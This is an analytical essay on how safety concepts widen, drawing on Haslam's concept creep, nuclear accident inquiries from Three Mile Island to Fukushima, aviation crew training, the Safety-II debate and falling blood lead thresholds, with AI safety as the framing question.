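# How safety concepts widen: precedents from engineering, occupational health and regulation, and what they suggest for AI safety

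## What it means for a safety concept to widen

Engineers, doctors and regulators seldom keep a fixed list of what counts as a safety matter. Over decades, they trace accidents to more causes, lower exposure limits, and take on harms that their predecessors left to others. People in nuclear power, workplace health and aviation have long faced the question of whether a field that calls more things "safety" is learning or losing its purpose. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has broadened well past its engineering sense.

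### The baseline sense of safety

*Safety aspects* (2014), a joint guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines safety in steps. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an unguarded blade or a tank under pressure. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Tolerable risk (the guide treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym) is the level that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. Safety is freedom from any risk above that level.

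Fearnley and Habli also start from safety science's definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They call this a dominant definition, especially in industry, but not the only one. It is the baseline here. The US military's standard on system safety, as quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, covers nearly the same harms. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

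The definition leaves open how to combine probability with severity. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 people. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, the same as for a ladder with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing one person. Yet a firm with fifty such ladders will lose a worker about every two years, while the plant has a 99% chance of running for a century without an explosion. Hazards with the same expected toll can produce quite different accident records and require quite different skills to manage.

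People decide which risks are acceptable. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), the first edition of the same guide, distinguishes evaluating risk, which it calls an empirical scientific activity, from judging safety, which depends on the society making the judgement. Both editions anticipate that this judgement will change. The 2014 text tells drafters to review the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable. It also describes "safe" as protection from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, so a product can stop being safe when someone discovers a hazard in it. Some of the widening that critics call dilution therefore follows from the definition.

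The baseline has also changed. In 1990 the definition of harm covered physical injury and damage to health or property, and by 2014 the environment had been added. Any measure of widening therefore depends on which year's definition is the baseline. Within compound terms, the meaning of "safety" can shift gradually, as in "product safety", or completely, as in "safety belt", according to a note in Electropedia's *safety* entry.

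### Haslam's account of concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual broadening of concepts related to harm "concept creep". He examined six: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice.

Bullying shows how a concept widens. Dan Olweus, who founded research on the subject in the 1970s, defined it as intentional, repeated negative actions by one or more people towards a child with less power. According to the extracts from Haslam's paper in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (Haidt 2016), researchers later applied the term to adults at work and to online conduct. They dropped the requirement of repetition, relaxed the one about power, and in workplace studies often relied on the victim's perception instead of intent. Under the loosest combination of these changes, an employee who once slights her manager unintentionally could count as a bully,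 though she meets none of Olweus's conditions.

Haslam describes two directions in which such changes occur. A concept creeps horizontally when it extends to a qualitatively new class of things or a new context, as when bullying came to include workplace bullying, cyberbullying and shunning. It creeps vertically when it extends to milder versions of what it already covered. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reports partial support from a computational study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that some of these concepts had broadened, but not all.

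Haslam suggests that concepts have widened mainly because cultural sensitivity to harm has risen. He also suggests that violence and adversity may have declined, which would allow people to apply the old words to lesser threats. Experiments on shifting judgement are relevant to this second explanation.

"Safety" is unusual in this family because it names something good. In *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, Kitsik (2025) describes widening as something that happens to a category of problems, when it becomes easier to use a term to point to a problem of that kind. For safety, the category is threats to safety, so fewer things count as safe as it widens.

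### Three kinds of widening

Haslam's two directions need some adjustment before they fit engineering and regulation, where a good deal of the growth has been in causes. Three kinds of widening are worth keeping apart:

- Horizontal widening takes in a new kind of harm, as when a factory's safety programme, set up to prevent crushed hands, begins to cover burnout.
- Vertical widening takes in milder or less probable forms of a harm already on the list, as when a noise limit meant to prevent deafness drops far enough to prevent slight hearing loss.
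- Causal widening keeps the same harms and adds causes, as when investigators of a crushed hand look past the worker and the missing guard to the length of the shift and the maintenance budget.

Haslam's vertical direction concerns severity. Risk also depends on probability, so a safety threshold can fall on that dimension too. For example, a field that used to ignore chances of death below one in ten thousand might start to act on a chance of one in a million.

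Haslam's scheme has no separate category for causal widening, though some of his examples seem to belong in one. He counts neglect as a horizontal extension of abuse because it brings in acts of omission. But a child who goes hungry because nobody feeds her suffers bodily harm, which "abuse" covered from the start. Including neglect adds a way of inflicting that harm. Similarly, he classes dropping intent from the definition of bullying as vertical creep, yet an unintended humiliation may hurt as much as a planned one. This affects the verdict because a field that finds a new cause of an old harm does not appear to have changed its purpose.

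Concepts can also contract. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* notes that, by Haslam's definition, a concept would be contracting rather than creeping if it came to exclude its less severe cases.

### Concept, remit and measurement

A remit is the range of matters on which a body has authority to act. A legislature can widen it, or a court can narrow it, without changing what anyone considers dangerous. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which exists to protect workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had lost their jobs. People can agree that discrimination is harmful and still disagree about whether a workplace safety agency should handle it.

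Measurement can also change while the definition of harm stays the same. A more sensitive instrument detects the same chemical in more workplaces, and a new box on a reporting form brings in more reports of the same injuries. In both cases, a graph of the totals may look as if the definition had changed.

In psychiatry, Haslam and colleagues distinguish concept creep from "psychiatrization", a broader trend that includes the growing reach of psychiatric institutions, rising rates of diagnosis and heavier use of services. Critics had long charged that successive editions of the DSM, the standard American diagnostic manual, loosened their criteria. Haslam and a co-author pooled studies that had diagnosed the same people under successive editions, from 1980 to 2013. They found no general loosening, although the criteria for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity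 disorder, had clearly relaxed. The addition of entirely new disorders may have mattered more than changes to existing criteria. Applying different criteria to the same patients is about the cleanest way to isolate a change in definition, and few safety fields have a comparable study.

### Why Haslam calls the process ambivalent

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) describes two competing explanations for why Western societies pay more attention to harm. One is that people are noticing cruelty and suffering that earlier generations ignored, and the other is that people are becoming more fragile. Haslam does not accept either as a complete explanation.

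One benefit of a broader concept is that it lets people recognise suffering that had no name and claim a remedy for it. Once negligent parenting counts as abuse, someone becomes responsible for stopping it. Haslam and colleagues also cite a finding that people with broader concepts of mental illness view seeking help more favourably, which may be a benefit where too few people seek it.

The costs Haslam has in mind are over-sensitivity to minor harms and the trivialising of severe ones. Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested the second directly in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, showing 1,819 American participants across five studies marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. All five studies supported the prediction that people who saw marginal examples would take the harm less seriously than those who saw severe ones. They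 also predicted that mixing marginal cases with severe ones would lower perceived seriousness disproportionately, but support for that was inconsistent. The trivialising effect looks real, at least among online volunteers who have just read some examples, but these studies don't establish whether it also affects people who manage hazards at work, such as a refinery manager with a maintenance budget.

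Haidt, who sees concept creep as a threat to free speech on campuses, finds horizontal creep often reasonable and blames most of the trouble on vertical creep, which lowers the threshold for what counts as harm. Applying that ranking to engineering would need further argument, because the ISO/IEC definition of tolerable risk allows the threshold to fall as knowledge improves.

Kitsik doubts that confusion is the real danger. Spanish uses one word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes, yet Spanish speakers don't confuse the two. People can likewise tell a grave case from a slight one when both carry the same label. She argues that a label changes where a community sends its money, time and effort, in two ways. Words like "harassment" stir emotions that draw people's attention to a problem. The more durable effect comes from institutions, which have committed themselves to dealing with whatever falls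 under the word, including anything newly added to the category. Similarly, if a plant has a "safety budget", classifying ergonomics as safety gives it a claim on that budget. Attention is limited, so other problems may get less of it.

She still accepts that categories can widen. She thinks a community's priorities should follow its current goals, and that once it has largely achieved one goal, it may reasonably turn to subtler, related problems. This is probably the best general defence of widening, but it depends on the old problem staying solved, which is less certain for explosions than for most problems.

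### Four tests

Whether a given widening was healthy depends on what followed. Four questions cover most of it.

1. Did the newly covered harm fall?
2. Did the field still attend to its core hazard, the harm that it was first set up to prevent?
3. Could the field still tell safe from unsafe?
4. Did its authority survive?

A wider definition raises the count of harm as soon as it takes effect. A comparison of harm before and after the change therefore has to use one definition throughout and allow for any decline that was already under way.

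The second question is meant to detect crowding out, which occurs when the core hazard loses attention, money or skill because other matters share its label. Accident totals are a poor guide where the core hazard is rare. The imaginary plant above would probably go a century without an accident whether or not anyone was checking its valves, so inspections, repairs, spending and the number of people who understand the process are better evidence.

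A concept passes the third test if it still separates designs that pass from designs that fail, and two competent inspectors with the same facts mostly agree on which are which. Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything as a safety issue could leave the word with no operational meaning. Standards writers have a milder version of the same worry. The ISO/IEC guide recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because "safety" there adds no information and may sound like a guarantee.

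The fourth concerns courts, legislatures and the people who have to comply. A body that extends its authority too far may lose the extension, and possibly some of its earlier authority too. An agency can also keep its authority for bad reasons, such as having stopped enforcing anything that would provoke a challenge.

A field can pass one test and fail another, and there is no formula for weighing the results against each other. Where the core hazard can kill hundreds of people at once, failing the second test should count heavily against passing the first.

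### Why precedents are weak evidence

Nuclear power, toxic substances, workplace health, oil refining, cars and aviation all have long records, but six fields is a small sample. If widening did good in 60% of all fields, a random sample of six would still consist entirely of successes about one time in twenty. The six are also not independent, since regulators borrow from one another.

The precedents are also far from a random sample. People tend to write the history of a widening after something memorable has happened, such as a disaster that a broader view might have prevented or a court defeat that a narrower one might have avoided. Much less is written about fields where the concept widened without trouble. Hindsight also makes causes look clearer than they were. After a refinery explodes, the neglected warning looks obvious, and people forget the many other warnings that came to nothing.

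The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison, since nobody can observe how many people would have died in oil refining under a narrower concept of safety. Deaths may fall after a field widens its concept because machines improved or dangerous work moved elsewhere. They may also fall because fields tend to widen their concept after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually closer to average.

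Precedents are better evidence of how something can happen than of how often it does. Where inspection reports, budgets and court rulings survive, they can show step by step whether a field kept paying attention to its core hazard as its safety concept widened. One well-documented field that did is enough to refute the claim that widening must dilute attention to the core hazard, and one that stopped paying attention is enough to refute the claim that widening is always a form of learning.

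## How accident investigations add causes

Nuclear power has some of the fullest records of causal widening. Reactor engineers have always tried to prevent a damaged core from releasing large amounts of radioactivity, but their list of possible causes has grown after each major accident, in roughly the same steps. First, an accident happens that the existing safety analysis did not cover. Investigators then trace it to a type of cause that nobody was responsible for managing. Regulators and companies write rules for that cause, hire specialists and set up training, and the specialists look for it in the next accident.

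### Equipment and the design basis

Early reactor safety was mainly about equipment. Designers listed the accidents that a plant had to withstand, known as its "design basis". The standard example is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Designers then calculated whether the emergency systems would keep the fuel cool even if one component failed.

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, describe an engineering tradition in which the operator was "an add-on" to the design. They also recall that engineers introduced fault-tree analysis, a method for working out how single failures combine into a large one, to make sure that the Minuteman missile would reach its target. Nobody can work on a missile in flight, but a reactor's crew can repair a fault or make it worse by trying.

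With a design basis, engineers can get a clear answer to whether a plant is safe enough by checking it against each accident on the list, but that answer may be wrong if the list is flawed.

### Three Mile Island and the operators

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, and the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The operators mistakenly believed that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. Part of the core melted. The small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The leak was much smaller than the pipe break that designers had prepared for, and the emergency systems could have handled it if the operators had left them running.

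The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident called inappropriate operator action the major factor, but found that deficient training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents had contributed to it. The commission held the utility, the equipment suppliers and the regulator responsible. It concluded that, given these problems, such an accident was "eventually inevitable", whether or not operator error explained this one. A regulator can act on causes like these more easily than on an individual's lapse, because it can inspect training courses and control panels.

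Specialists soon took up the new cause. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) published *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* for the NRC's own inquiry ten months after the accident. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to promote high standards in running plants, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history by the trade body NEI. The NRC placed at least two resident inspectors at every site.

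Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms in the 1980s, according to NEI's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants*. Under these procedures, an operator who sees pressure falling responds to that, without first working out which accident is under way. Formal rules took longer. The NRC published its final regulation on training programmes in April 1993, fourteen years after the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. It calls the process cumbersome and slow but credits the outcome with real safety improvements.

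The NRC also had to estimate the safety benefit of better training. It scored one proposal on the training and qualifications of operating staff using best estimates that the proposal would reduce operator error by 17% and maintenance error by 28%. Its analysts applied the lower error rates to key accident scenarios, calculated how much less often the accidents would occur, and converted the result into expected radiation dose, in man-rem per reactor-year.

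To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years, operators mishandle it one time in 100, and the resulting accident would give the surrounding population a total dose of 5 million man-rem. The expected dose is then 50 man-rem per reactor-year, and cutting operator error by 17% would reduce it by 8.5 man-rem. The 17% is a forecast, so the calculation doesn't show that the training worked. But engineers can express the benefit of a stronger pump or a second valve in the same unit, so the regulator could compare operator error, the new cause, with the old ones.

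### Chernobyl and "safety culture"

In August 1986, four months after the explosion at Chernobyl, Soviet scientists told experts in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules while preparing an electrical test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this account plausible and based its first report on it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of that position, only flagrant violations could have turned the reactor's design drawbacks into a disaster.

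In the same report INSAG coined the term "safety culture". It later tried to define the term in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Well-written procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. INSAG admitted that there was no consensus on what the term meant, and that attitudes are intangible, so an assessor has to infer them from tangible signs such as training, staffing and audits. It also expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already." It responded with a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves, which it distinguished from a yes/no checklist.

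By then, two Soviet committees had produced new evidence that cast doubt on INSAG's original account of the accident. INSAG's revised report, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), withdrew or qualified several accusations against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's position in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade. | No such rule existed, though there should have been one. |
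| They ran all eight main pumps at once. | No document forbade it, though excessive flow in some pumps broke procedure. |
| They disabled the emergency core cooling. | The chief engineer had approved it, and it probably made no difference to the accident. |
| They disabled a trip that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped. | Normal procedures required this at low power. |
| They left too few control rods in the core. | This was a violation, but its real danger was one that the operators seem not to have known about. |

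That danger came from the reactor's design. In the state it had reached that night, more steam in the core meant more power, which made more steam. The control rods, which should have stopped this, had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power, and full insertion took 18 seconds. The operators could not easily see how close they were to this condition, because the computer that calculated the relevant margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each reading.

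INSAG thought the rods probably triggered the accident, but said that nobody may ever know for certain. Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation told other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. The Soviet experts did not mention the flaw in Vienna.

INSAG still faulted the operators, who had changed the test procedure on the spot and started at 200 megawatts because they could not reach the planned 700. But it moved the emphasis to the reactor's design, and it extended its criticism of poor safety culture from the plant to the organisations that had designed, built and regulated it.

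This episode does not fully fit the pattern in which each inquiry adds a cause. For six years, the most authoritative international account of the accident emphasized the staff's actions and contained too little about a shutdown system that could make an emergency worse. Crowding out thus occurred within the core hazard itself, as one cause drew attention away from another. An inquiry can name a new type of cause on the basis of poor evidence, and people with an interest in defending a reactor design may willingly supply that evidence.

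Safety culture also does worse than a control panel on the third of the earlier tests, which is whether people in the field can still tell safe from unsafe. INSAG wrote that disabling the emergency cooling probably did not affect the accident, yet it counted the act as a sign of poor safety culture. That is reasonable, since people who switch off protection lightly will one day switch off something they need. But if investigators can find poor safety culture even in acts that did no harm, they are unlikely ever to report that it was absent. Inspectors who interview the same shift may also disagree about its attitudes, whereas engineers can measure a graphite rod and agree on its length. Safety culture became a field despite these problems. According to the IAEA's *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety*, the accident led countries to adopt the idea. In 2016, thirty years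 after the accident, the agency held an international conference on human and organisational factors.

### Fukushima and events beyond the design basis

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and within an hour a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's defences allowed for struck it. In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, describes how the water disabled the electrical equipment, which was in the basement. The instruments then went dark, so the operators could not see what was happening inside the reactors. The reactors had shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, although Leveson writes that the flooding kept the operators from shutting down the nuclear reaction. But the operators could no longer cool the fuel, which goes on producing heat for days after a shutdown, and three cores melted.

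A commission set up by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made. It blamed collusion between the plant's owner, the government and the regulators, who had known the plant was vulnerable and put off fixing it.

Planning for events beyond the design basis began before Fukushima. France introduced control-room instructions for such accidents after Three Mile Island, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. In 1988 the NRC finalised a rule on station blackout, the loss of both outside power and the plant's own emergency supply. But planners generally assumed an emergency would involve one reactor and last a few hours, whereas at Fukushima several reactors lost power at once, for days.

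In 2012 the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to keep portable pumps and generators where a flood or earthquake would not destroy them, and in 2019 it made this a permanent rule. European regulators revised their shared reference levels for existing reactors. UJV, a Czech nuclear research institute, took this and other changes into account when it updated a method for assessing plants' defences.

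This widening was partly causal, because regulators gave more weight to external natural events that disable every safety system together, and partly vertical, because they began to act on risks they had previously thought too unlikely to plan for. The portable pump works the same way whatever caused the blackout. A rule that protects a function, such as cooling, depends less on whether anyone has thought of every way to lose it.

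### Aviation and the cockpit crew

Commercial aviation went through a similar change at about the same time. In March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. Ale and colleagues list some of the circumstances, including flights diverted to a small airport, a captain far more experienced than his co-pilot, controllers with limited English, and take-off in poor visibility. Airlines considered each of these routine. One captain began his take-off without clearance and dismissed his flight engineer's question about whether the other plane had left the runway. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain concentrated on a landing-gear problem and his crew failed to make him understand how little fuel was left.

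Both crews were qualified and both aircraft could fly, so equipment failure and lack of individual skill explained little. Investigators added another cause, the way crew members share information and challenge their captain. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, United started a training programme in 1981, and regulators later required airline crews to train in crew resource management, which teaches junior officers to speak up and captains to listen.

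We can't tell from accident rates how much of aviation's later improvement is due to this training, because fatal crashes are rare and engines, navigation and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. A more direct test is to give trained and untrained crews the same fault in a simulator and compare how often someone in the crew catches it.

### What happened to accident rates

Only one core melt at a US commercial power plant has been large enough to change policy, which is too few to show a trend. Regulators therefore count precursors, events that could have led to core damage but did not. The NRC's March 2009 *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that significant events, such as a shutdown with complications or degraded safety equipment, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from over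 500 a year to about 50 among 104 reactors. Accident precursors also became rarer and less likely to lead to core damage.

A change in definitions is unlikely to explain all of these large declines, since an automatic shutdown is easy to count. Their causes are less clear. The series start six years after Three Mile Island, so they miss the first reforms. Many American reactors were new in 1985, and new plants have more faults. Owners also had a commercial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns, because a plant that is shut down can't sell electricity. The regulator was also reporting on its own success.

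Averages can also hide a single bad plant. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors and an accredited training programme, and the national figures looked excellent at the time.

The figures are still much better evidence than most safety fields can offer, because they measure the core hazard. If the field had become absorbed in training courses while its valves decayed, the figures would have shown it. I would read them differently if emergency shutdowns had risen while the number of training certificates grew, but that did not happen.

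### What it cost

American reactors became far more expensive over the same era, and many people blame safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) used fifty years of American construction data to separate the causes. It found that, unexpectedly, repeating an existing design cost more than building it the first time. MIT News reported that safety regulation could explain some of the excess cost but was only one of numerous factors.

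In *Nuclear Power*, a review of the study, Van Doren says that plant costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. He points to falling "materials deployment productivity", roughly the amount of steel and concrete workers put in place for a given amount of labour.

The think tank IFP attributes more of the cost increase to regulation, which it says made plants steadily more burdensome to build. It notes that indirect costs made up 72% of the increase in the study's sample of plants built between 1976 and 1988, which points to a large rise in spending on engineers and managers. It also cites a later OECD study of cost estimates from 2010 to 2020, which found that indirect costs were again the main driver.

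But 72% is not an estimate of what safety rules cost. An engineer may redesign a pipe support because a rule changed, because the first design was wrong, or because work began before the drawings were finished, and the accounts record all three as engineering hours. Safety rules also add concrete and steel, which count as direct costs. The lessons of Three Mile Island can't explain increases that came before the accident in 1979, and IFP dates the growth of regulatory requirements to the late 1960s and early 1970s. These figures are too coarse to isolate the cost of addressing new causes, which would require a study that tracked individual rules.

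In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a newsletter series he calls work in progress, Pielke argues that the American increases reflected policy choices, since several other countries avoided them. If he is right, taking new causes seriously does not have to be ruinous. French operators also redesigned control rooms and improved training after 1979. How a country changes its rules may matter more than how many causes the rules cover, especially if it changes them while plants are half built.

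Any assessment of a wider safety concept should include its cost, because higher costs can cause harm elsewhere. If a utility burns coal because a reactor has become too expensive, people die from air pollution, and reactor safety statistics don't include those deaths.

### Safety-II, or defining safety by what goes right

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, proposed changing the meaning of safety itself, which the widenings described so far had not changed. He uses "Safety-I" for the view that safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and "Safety-II" for the view that it means that as many things as possible go right.

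He starts by observing that accidents are rare compared with ordinary work. Designs and procedures never fit the real situation exactly, so people adjust all the time, and these adjustments are usually why the system works. Occasionally similar adjustments combine badly and something goes wrong. On this view success and failure have the same origin, so an investigator should first understand how the work normally succeeds. Suppressing variation in what people do would also suppress the adaptations that keep things running. Safety-II also has a practical appeal for managers, because money spent on prevention looks wasted when nothing goes wrong for years, while money spent on making work go well brings returns every day.

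This argument has merit, and Ale and colleagues accept much of it. They note that when workers protest by following every regulation to the letter, operations slow down or stop, so bending rules must be part of normal work. They also describe a "denominator problem". Investigators can't tell whether a deviation is dangerous without knowing how common it is when nothing goes wrong, and accident files don't contain that information. Suppose investigators find that crews skipped a checklist item in half of all crashes. If crews also skip it on half of all uneventful flights, the crash figure is no evidence that skipping it is dangerous.

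They object to the new definition because people usually know what failure is, but success is often unclear or simply means that nothing failed. For example, it is hard to say whether a car running on a small emergency spare wheel counts as a success, since it works but not as its designers intended. If success just means the absence of failure, Safety-II is the same as Safety-I. If success means that the system functions well, it is not necessarily connected with safety, since a company could construct a better building but injure more workers. They add that the methods of Safety-II are essentially qualitative, which makes it difficult to compare costs with benefits.

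They also worry that an engineer who expects the crew to improvise has less reason to analyse what could go wrong. Trusting people to cope costs less in the short run than doing that analysis and installing protection. At Tenerife, each routine circumstance could have passed for intelligent coping until they combined to cause the collision.

Leveson, who has argued against Safety-II since at least 2020, is harsher. She calls Safety-I a caricature, because engineers have worked to prevent accidents for at least a century. She also objects to Hollnagel's statement that it is more important that things go right than that they do not go wrong. If "going right" means that a chemical plant meets its daily quota and "going wrong" means that it poisons its neighbours, she finds the statement appalling. If "going right" means having no accident and "going wrong" means having one, the statement makes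 no sense, because both things it compares are the avoidance of accidents.

Her other main objection is that people learn the wrong lesson from success. A nurse who skips a step a hundred times without harm concludes that skipping it is safe, but the conditions that make it dangerous may not have arisen yet. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a massive overdose. She uses Fukushima to show the limits of adaptability, since even trained and resourceful operators can do little without instruments or power.

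Leveson's alternative, which she calls Safety-III, widens the range of causes further but still defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. She treats accidents as failures to control a hazard and looks for the reasons throughout a system, including its managers, its software and the information that passes between them. In one hospital, patients went into surgery without a drug they needed. The operation was new, nobody had told the nurse that it required the drug, the doctor's handover did not cover it, and the electronic record did not say whose task it was. Investigators identified these causes only after the third occurrence. A conventional inquiry would have blamed the nurse instead.

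Hollnagel has partly answered the charge that he would abandon prevention. In a 2015 white paper, he and two co-authors proposed combining the two approaches, with Safety-II complementing Safety-I. This proposal is a better response to the practical objections than to the logical ones. Studying normal work is a sound research method under either definition of safety, and Ale and colleagues describe a British railway project that does something similar, using records of ordinary train movements to find out why drivers pass red signals. Safety-II's definition of safety is the weak part, because Hollnagel later argued for managing productivity, quality, safety and reliability together, and a firm that treats them as a single subject can report progress in "safety" because its output has risen.

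### Why a fixed harm makes growth easier to check

Adding causes to an accident analysis doesn't change what counts as harm, whereas widening the definition of harm does. A reactor meltdown counted as a harm in 1975 and still does, whether the analyst blames a pipe, an operator or a regulator. This makes adding causes the strongest precedent for widening a safety concept in a healthy way. It also keeps new work tied to the central hazard, because a control-room psychologist and a pump engineer are both trying to prevent the same accident.

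The advantage depends on people agreeing on what counts as harm. Leveson defines safety by the losses that a system's stakeholders consider unacceptable, so the losses to prevent are fixed within one project but can differ in the next. If stakeholders may include lost profit or a damaged reputation, her definition can widen horizontally as far as they like.

Causal widening has no natural stopping point, either. Ale and colleagues mention an old argument over whether high water or a low dike causes a flood, and conclude that how far to trace causes depends on costs and benefits, and is therefore a political question. At Three Mile Island, an investigator could trace the accident from the valve to the operator, the training budget and then the utility's shareholders, and find something to improve at each step. Beyond some point, a dollar spent on the valve prevents more harm than a dollar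 spent on a more distant cause. Because the harm to be prevented stays the same as causes are added, the kind of arithmetic the NRC applied to training can at least give an estimate of where that point lies.

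## How limits fall as measurement improves

Poisoning comes in degrees. A child with convulsions from lead is plainly ill, but one who has lost three IQ points to lead looks healthy, and the loss shows up only in a statistical comparison with other children. Over sixty years, American health officials extended their concern from the first kind of harm to the second, a very clear case of vertical widening. Regulators of radiation and benzene moved in the same direction but met more resistance.

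### Blood lead, from 60 to 3.5

Laboratories report blood lead in micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre), or µg/dL. The CDC, the US public health agency, lists the values that have guided how doctors interpret children's tests.

| Value (µg/dL) | Period | What the CDC called it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1960–1970 | no label |
| 40 | 1970–1975 | undue absorption |
| 30 | 1975–1985 | undue absorption, then from 1978 an elevated level |
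| 25 | 1985–1991 | an elevated level |
| 10 | 1991–2012 | "level of concern" |
| 5 | 2012–2021 | "reference value" |
| 3.5 | since 2021 | "reference value" |

In the 1960s doctors looked for clinical lead poisoning, whose signs include stomach pain, convulsions and swelling of the brain. The lower limits of 40 and 30 also covered children without symptoms. By the mid-1970s laboratories could detect lead interfering with haemoglobin production in children who felt well.

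The next reductions followed studies of intelligence and behaviour. Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected baby teeth, which preserve a record of past lead exposure, from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (1979), they reported that the 58 children with high lead levels scored about four IQ points lower than the 100 with low levels. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels also rated the high-lead group as more distractible. Two psychologists later attacked Needleman's methods and set off a misconduct inquiry, which cleared him.

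By then other teams had followed children from birth in Boston, Cincinnati and the Australian smelting town of Port Pirie. The Boston team found that babies with at least 10 µg/dL of lead in their umbilical cord blood scored nearly five points lower on tests of mental development than those with the least. These cohort studies were the main support for the 1991 cut to 10 µg/dL.

Bruce Lanphear and colleagues then pooled data on 1,333 children from seven cohorts in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005). IQ was about four points lower at a blood lead level of 10 µg/dL than at 2.4, but only about two points lower at 20 than at 10. Lead seemed to do more damage per microgram at low levels. Poverty raises lead exposure and lowers test scores, so imperfect adjustment for it could explain some of this pattern, but no one has found a level below which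 the effect disappears. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues state in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (2021) that there is no known safe level.

Over the same period, average blood lead in children aged one to five fell from about 15 µg/dL in the late 1970s to below 1 by the late 2010s, according to federal surveys. The drop also appears when the threshold is held fixed. About 88% of young children were at or above the 1991 threshold of 10 µg/dL in the late 1970s, compared with about 9% around 1990 and under 1% by 2010. *Lead in the Blood of Children*, a federal statistics page, shows that the share of children in poverty at or above today's threshold of 3.5 µg/dL fell from 29.6% in 1999–2004 to 1.7% in 2017–2020.

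Most of the early fall in blood lead levels came from removing lead from petrol, not from lowering the medical threshold alone. The removal began partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. But when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in 1985 to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%, it counted the benefits to children's health, including for children whose levels were well below the old threshold of 60. Under the 1960 definition, few children would have counted as harmed.

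### A limit that follows the average

The 2012 change differed in kind from the earlier ones. The CDC dropped the phrase "level of concern" and set its reference value at the 97.5th percentile of young children's blood lead, to identify the 2.5% with the highest levels. CDC's *Blood Lead Reference Value* describes the number as a screening tool, not a health-based or regulatory standard. The 2021 cut to 3.5 µg/dL required only a new survey. If every child's blood lead halved, the next revision would halve the threshold, and roughly one child in forty would again exceed it.

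A percentile is a sensible way to decide whom to help first when no level is known to be safe. It does not work as a measure of progress, because a city will always have a top 2.5%. Parents may also take a result below the value to mean that their child is safe, but CDC warns that the child is not necessarily free from harm.

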